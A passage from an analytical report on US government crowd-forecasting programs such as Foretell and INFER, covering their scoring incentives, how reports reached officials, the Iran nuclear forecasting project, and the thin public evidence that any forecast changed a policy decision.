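Foretell's scenarios described the world three to seven years ahead, but most of its questions covered periods from a few months to about three years. The developers chose shorter periods partly because forecasts over them are more accurate. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an analyst's reflections on forecasting published in the CIA's journal, reported the same pattern for intelligence estimates, whose accuracy fell sharply beyond a few years. Analysts were good at extending existing trends but poor at predicting when a trend would break.

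Long questions also exposed a flaw in Foretell's scoring. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that forecasters could improve their expected score by entering a probability they didn't believe, because the platform averaged their daily errors over the time a question was open. If an event happened after two weeks, the forecasts from those weeks determined the whole score, but if it never happened and the question ran for a year, the first two weeks counted for only 2/52 of the score.

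Suppose a forecaster believes that there is a 10 percent chance of the event happening at the end of two weeks and no chance of it happening later. If the forecaster enters *p* for the first two weeks and zero afterwards, the expected error is:

0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

This is lowest when *p* is 74 percent, even though the forecaster believes the chance is 10 percent. The distortion grows with the question's duration. The same formula gives a best entry of 85 percent for a two-year question and 92 percent for a four-year one.

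At least one leading forecaster had noticed that long-running questions gave him a reason to overstate the chance of an early "yes". On a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025, a member of Foretell's top 1 percent commented that a "yes" would earn him many points. The question could not resolve "no" for about five years, and he expected not to care about his score by then. Sempere and Lawsen concluded that he was no longer reporting his true probability.

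They did not show that such behavior had distorted Foretell's crowd forecasts. Their example of a suspicious pattern came from Good Judgment Open, another site with the same kind of scoring, and they doubted that forecasters there were deliberately inflating their numbers. The flaw affects questions that can end early, such as those about lawsuits or invasions, but not questions that cover a fixed period, such as the one on job postings. They also proposed a revised scoring formula that platforms could use to correct the flaw.

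The developers replied to the horizon objection that short-term questions can be signposts to a more distant future. Bobby W. likewise recommends that analysts give officials a set of indicators for each possible future and review them together regularly. Lifland prefers near-term questions because they show sooner which side of a disagreement has the better model of the world and give forecasters feedback in time to use it. Much government work is also short-term. Bobby W. describes judgments about the immediate effects of new events as the most common and most accurate kind of intelligence analysis.

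This argument is a good defense of short-term questions, but it doesn't justify every inference from them to a scenario. An indicator can move as expected even if the scenario doesn't happen, and nobody can know whether it will until the scenario's date. Foretell's scenarios were set in 2025, three years after it became part of INFER.

### A number without its reasons

Suppose a crowd forecast gives a 7 percent chance of conflict between two countries within a year. Forecasters could reach that same number because they think deterrence is working, in which case an official might leave policy alone, or because they think the attacker needs another 18 months to prepare, in which case the official should use that time. Bobby W. compares this to sports, saying that analysts are best at scouting reports on the opposing team, while policymakers expect the final score. He thinks officials also need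 to know who the main actors are, what drives them and what would signal a change.

Written rationales can supply some of this. One professional interviewed by Samotin and colleagues said that officials struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them, which neither the ICPM nor ACE had systematically summarized. INFER did more, issuing alert reports when a crowd forecast moved significantly and explaining the movement using news events and forecasters' rationales. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists these reports, which covered subjects such as protests in Russia and chip production in China.

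Forecasters wrote about nine rationales for every ten forecasts, but the program's scoring gave them little reason to write good ones. Foretell ranked forecasters against each other, so anyone who shared a useful insight helped their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen warned that forecasters who shared insights would fall behind those who didn't. Lifland, who was not writing specifically about Foretell, found that other forecasters moved toward his estimates when he explained them, so he did better by staying silent. He suggested prizes for insightful comments, as well as competition between teams, which Foretell already had. RAND later took a step in this direction. Its *Forecasting Best Practices* features one participant with the top accuracy score and another who had written the month's best rationale.

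Stebbins and colleagues offer a fuller answer in their May 2026 paper for government analysts. They propose using forecasts within structured techniques analysts already know, such as scenario planning and red team analysis, in which a group reasons from an adversary's point of view. An official would then see the probability in an assessment that also explained the actors and their motives. The forecast would make the assessment's uncertainty explicit, and the analyst would remain responsible for the advice. The proposal also addresses the bureaucratic barriers the interviewees described, because analysts would add to their methods without giving up their role.

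The proposal's value depends on the techniques it builds on. In fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles and found strong evidence for trained human forecasters and for statistical prediction. He found little evidence that scenario-based foresight methods work, largely because practitioners have shown little interest in testing them. Combining forecasts with scenarios may still be sensible, but finding out would require comparing decisions made with and without the combined method. Scherer's review also found that even accurate predictions often go unused.

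## How the forecasts reached officials, and the evidence of influence

CSET made Foretell's results public. INFER sent regular reports to government offices and held workshops with intelligence and defense experts. RAND later used forecasts in its own research. The forecasts reached officials, but there is little public evidence that officials acted on them.

### What officials said they wanted

Perry World House, a policy research center at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts about what would make crowd forecasts useful. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that most preferred percentages to phrases. Under the intelligence community's standards, "likely" can mean anything from 55 to 80 percent, and most interviewees put "moderately likely" somewhere between 50 and 75 percent.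 One policymaker asked for figures rounded to the nearest 5 so they would not look more precise than they were.

Interviewees also wanted to know who the forecasters were, why the platform had selected them, who designed the question, and what evidence raised or lowered the probability. Most worried that forecasts would be overlooked, so they wanted them included in briefings that officials already read, such as the President's Daily Brief.

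Ciocca and colleagues blamed the failure of earlier programs partly on the lack of a clear user. Researchers had improved the science of forecasting without deciding who in government would use it or talking enough to those people. The benefits of forecasting were also harder to see than those of a stealth aircraft. The programs also got stuck between finishing the research and finding an agency willing to adopt it, a gap defense officials call the valley of death.

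These interviews are almost certainly the ones behind the study of barriers by Samotin and colleagues. Michael Horowitz is an author of both publications, and both report 25 interviews. The interview questions printed in the white paper also include how to get new initiatives "past the R&D stage" and make them permanent, which is the main question in the other study. The two therefore count as one body of evidence, although they summarize it differently. The white paper reports that policymakers saw benefits in having both classified and unclassified platforms, and it recommends both. In the other study, an unclassified platform alone was the more popular choice.

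Many of the interviewees were close to the interviewers. Of the 23 entries on the white paper's list, eight are for people with fellowships at Perry World House itself, and only three are for people then working in the executive branch. Open Philanthropy, which funded INFER, also paid for the white paper. The interviews offer sensible advice on designing a forecasting service, but weaker evidence that busy officials would use one.

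### From public briefs to monthly reports

CSET mostly shared Foretell's forecasts with officials the way think tanks usually do, by publishing briefs and holding public events. At one event, CSET's Michael Page and Catherine Aiken presented the Pentagon-Silicon Valley study. Apart from the few officials who had taken part in that study, policymakers had to come across the forecasts as any other reader would.

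INFER came closer to what the interviewees described. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, INFER's website offered monthly summaries by email, plus one or two alerts a month when a crowd forecast moved notably. Its blog explained new questions and sometimes examined the crowd's mistakes. Posts on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog* include one on whether American allies would join export controls on chips for China, and another on a monkeypox question where the crowd had given the eventual outcome only a 30 percent chance.

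Snapshot reports were the main product for government. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive lists 27 issue reports from March 2022 to May 2024, each on one strategic question that staff had broken into parts. From June to September 2023, INFER also sent government stakeholders monthly reports on elections, diplomacy and other political events in three regions.

The issue reports described how the forecasts had changed and the reasoning behind them. Stakeholders valued this context at least as much as the forecasts, according to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022). That year the staff began asking forecasters to explain why they might be wrong, which gave analysts arguments against the crowd's view as well as for it.

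Much of this reasoning probably came from a small group. In 2022 INFER paid 86 "Pro Forecasters", chosen for their performance, who made nearly 20,000 of the season's roughly 33,000 forecasts. They had a better record than the site's average, but an official who knew only that INFER had 2,500 registered users might think the forecasts came from a much broader group.

In 2023 INFER started using large language models to summarize forecasters' rationales, which saves analysts from reading hundreds of comments. However, a summary of common themes can easily leave out an unusual comment that may be the most useful one, such as a forecaster's reason for expecting a crisis that everyone else has dismissed.

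After moving to RAND, the initiative shifted its emphasis to research projects. The archive lists no snapshot reports after May 2024. RAND (2025) described RFI as a "methods center" within one of its research divisions, and the initiative hired six of its best forecasters to mentor RAND's analysts.

### Iran's nuclear program, from workshop to heatmap

INFER's work on Iran is the best-documented case of this process. The staff worked with Beth Sanner, an INFER adviser and former deputy director of national intelligence, to reduce the issue to whether Iran will produce a nuclear weapon. In its explanation of the project, INFER says it chose the subject for its importance to international security and US interests, and names no agency that had asked for the work. The workshops on Iran did include people from inside and outside the US intelligence and defense sectors, according to INFER's *Looking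 back* (2023).

The project split the question into three drivers, meaning influences on whether Iran would build a weapon, and wrote forecast questions for each:

- **External threats:** Will anyone attack an Iranian nuclear or missile facility in the next six months?
- **Preferences inside Iran:** Will Ali Khamenei flee the country or cease to be Supreme Leader before 1 March 2024?
- **International incentives:** Will Iran announce before 2025 that it is leaving the 2015 nuclear deal?

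The first questions opened in the summer of 2023 and drew more forecasters than most. One was whether international inspectors would find uranium enriched to 90 percent, the level typically used in weapons, by the end of 2024. Inspectors had already found particles enriched to 83.7 percent. A hundred people made 1,029 forecasts on the question (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *By 31 December 2024, will uranium enriched to 90% or more*, 2023). The crowd's final forecast was a 0 percent chance, and inspectors reported no such find.

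The forecast of an attack moved much more. In INFER's *Will there be an attack on an Iranian nuclear- or missile-related facility* (2023), the crowd forecast was 7 percent at the end of the first scoring period, on 11 September 2023. It was 12 percent a month later, just after the Hamas attack on Israel, and 29 percent when the question closed on 19 April 2024. A monthly report could alert analysts watching for signs of escalation to a rise like that.

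INFER issued its first report on the nuclear question in October 2023, with a computer-written summary of the forecasters' reasoning. The November report added a heatmap, a colored chart showing which way each forecast pushed the answer to the larger question. That month INFER also began reporting on Iran's influence over armed groups in the region. By May 2024 it had issued 15 reports on the two subjects, more than half of its issue reports.

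The heatmap addressed a practical problem, because officials can't easily tell what a dozen separate probabilities mean for one strategic question. But to color the chart, someone has to decide whether each event makes the strategic outcome more or less likely. INFER counted greater outside hostility as a reason for Iran to want a weapon as a deterrent, but an attack could also destroy the equipment Iran needs to build one. The crowd forecast the chance of an attack but not which of these effects would be stronger, so the direction shown on the chart depended on its designers' judgment. Page had found the same kind of disagreement about factors involving the tech sector.

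INFER's blog was more open about disagreement. Frick (2023), in *What's next for the Iran nuclear deal?*, showed four experts the crowd's 11 percent forecast that Iran would leave the deal before 2025. Two thought it too high and one thought it about right. The fourth, Kimberly Donovan of the Atlantic Council, put the chance at 25 to 30 percent because closer ties with China could soften the effect of Western sanctions. An official could use her explanation to decide what to watch, whether or not the crowd's number was right. The crowd later lowered its forecast, as the first two experts had thought it should, and a subsequent snapshot in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Iran* gives a 1 percent chance.

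INFER's account of the project ends with the delivery of the summaries and charts. It describes how they would help analysts but gives no example of an analyst using one in an assessment. Later checking is harder because the program's closing archive does not list the snapshot reports among the materials it keeps.

### The platforms planned inside government

INFER meant to put forecasting inside government as well as send reports there. In September 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced at a Perry World House conference that the National Intelligence Council would launch a forecasting platform the following year. Ciocca and colleagues described INFER's public site as the first of three and expected the other two, for civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community, to follow later in 2022.

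In December 2022 INFER promised an internal site for the whole US government in 2023, but it missed that date. A year later, INFER's review of 2023 listed even minor new features, such as emojis in comments, but no government site. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, classified sites were still only a goal when INFER ended.

INFER therefore probably never opened a classified site. Its staff would have had every reason to mention one in their annual reviews, even if they could not describe its questions. It is harder to tell whether the National Intelligence Council opened the new classified platform that the white paper says it would host. One of the paper's tables lists INFER itself as the council's program, while the main text says ARLIS designed and operated INFER. The council could have built a separate platform without telling the public.

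The lack of a classified platform probably limited INFER's influence. Analysts could have used secret information in their forecasts there and seen the results alongside their other work. Instead, an analyst who wanted to cite a forecast in a classified report had to take it from a public website. Nobody required analysts to do this, and colleagues might distrust the source.

### How far each case got

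A forecast can influence an official to different degrees. The program may make it available without anyone in government asking for it. Government staff may request it or help choose its subject. An analyst may cite it in an assessment or study. There may also be evidence that it changed a decision, such as an official's statement that the government acted differently because of it. For each case, the table lists the strongest use that public sources support.

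| Case | What the sources report | Strongest supported use |
|---|---|---|
| Foretell's studies, 2020–21 | CSET's own researchers analyzed the forecasts | Cited in an analysis |
| US lead in microelectronics, 2022 | Government partners helped choose the subject | Requested by government |
| Semiconductor supply chains, 2023 | INFER gave analysts warning signs to monitor | Made available |
| Iran, 2023–24 | Government experts joined workshops; INFER issued 15 reports | Made available |
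| Cosmic Bazaar, 2023 | A British government platform asked the same questions | Made available |
| Phoenix Challenge, 2023 | Seminar participants compared their forecasts with the crowd's | Made available |
| Chinese lithography, 2024 | RAND researchers compared the crowd with analysts | Made available |
| Russian disinformation, 2024 | RAND researchers received a one-year outlook | Made available |
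| Global security hotspots, 2024 | RFI collected forecasts for a US government stakeholder | Requested by government |

Foretell ranks highest only because the people who ran it also wrote the analysis. A citation by an intelligence agency would be much stronger evidence of influence. Iran is a borderline case. Some government experts were willing to take part in the project's workshops, but INFER does not name an office that asked for forecasts.

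INFER's semiconductor forecasts come closest to being tied to a specific policy decision. In 2022 it issued four reports on whether the United States would regain a two-generation lead in microelectronics. INFER says it chose that year's subjects with partners in the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the State Department and elsewhere. *Cultivate Forecasts Overview*, a page on the software review site Cuspera, lists a more senior client, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It says workshops, quarterly reviews and custom reports "informed policy decisions", but it doesn't name a decision, and the wording probably comes from Cultivate Labs, which sells the software.

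In the summer of 2022 Congress made a decision that the forecasts could have informed when it passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave the semiconductor industry about $52 billion. INFER's review of the year does not connect its reports with the act, although INFER would have had good reason to publicize a link to such a large program. INFER returned to semiconductors in June 2023 with a report on possible supply disruptions, and its description of that work also follows it only as far as the analysts who received it.

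The British government gets its own staff to forecast on Cosmic Bazaar, a platform run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). That year INFER and Cosmic Bazaar asked their forecasters identical questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. Adam Russell said the platforms had already had a positive impact on policy and decision-making, but the announcement included no example. At the end of the year INFER reported gaining "comparative insight" from the exercise but did not say where the two crowds had differed.

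Ciocca and colleagues had proposed Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, mainly citing its size and the range of departments taking part. Both are achievements, given how many earlier American programs stalled, but thousands of civil servants can join a platform without any minister seeing a forecast. The white paper names no British decision that the platform influenced and gives no accuracy figures.

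Senior officials and policy experts saw forecasts directly at the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar funded by the Defense Department. INFER worked with one of the presenters to ask the participants and INFER's own crowd the same questions about AI, mass media and misinformation. The two groups differed strikingly on the immediate risks, and INFER says this prompted further discussion at the event. The Swift Centre's director recommends using forecasts this way, so that a gap between estimates leads people to explain their estimates. It is also easy to arrange, because nobody has to get a forecast into an official report. INFER did not report whether any participant changed their mind.

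RAND's account of 2024 mostly describes work in progress. Its researchers used crowd forecasts to study whether China could make advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, despite US export controls. They were comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. Ying Yi Dang, a fellow on the project, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that the results "will help inform proposed policy actions". Even if they did, officials could still reject the proposals.

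Another team, studying Russian propaganda, used forecasts about Germany, where elections were due in 2025, to look a year ahead and develop countermeasures. Researchers studying African security planned to use forecasts in public commentaries. Forecasts could plausibly influence officials in these ways, because officials may trust a RAND study more than a number on a website. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the forecasts changed a study's conclusions or only supported what the researchers already thought.

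The hotspots project had a more direct link to government. RFI collected forecasts for an unnamed US government stakeholder on economic crises in South America and Africa, conflict in Syria, Chinese AI, and the risk of hostile action in the South China and Yellow Seas. It said the forecasts were part of a wider effort to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. This is good evidence that someone in government wanted the forecasts, but officials could become more aware of such events without changing any plans.

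None of these accounts identifies a decision that a forecast changed. RAND's closing notice says only that the crowd's estimates helped "inform RAND research and policy analysis", without naming a study. Most of the accounts come from the programs themselves, whose staff had to persuade funders, forecasters and future clients that the work mattered. A clear success would have helped them do so, which makes the lack of examples more telling.

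The staff may have had successes they could not publicize or did not know about. An analyst could read a public forecast, use it in a classified assessment and never tell INFER. The public knows roughly how often intelligence products cited the ICPM only because an insider gave interviewers an estimate. Even a citation would not prove influence, since officials weigh many sources and may not remember which one changed their minds. The best way to find out would be to ask the analysts who received the Iran reports what they did with them.
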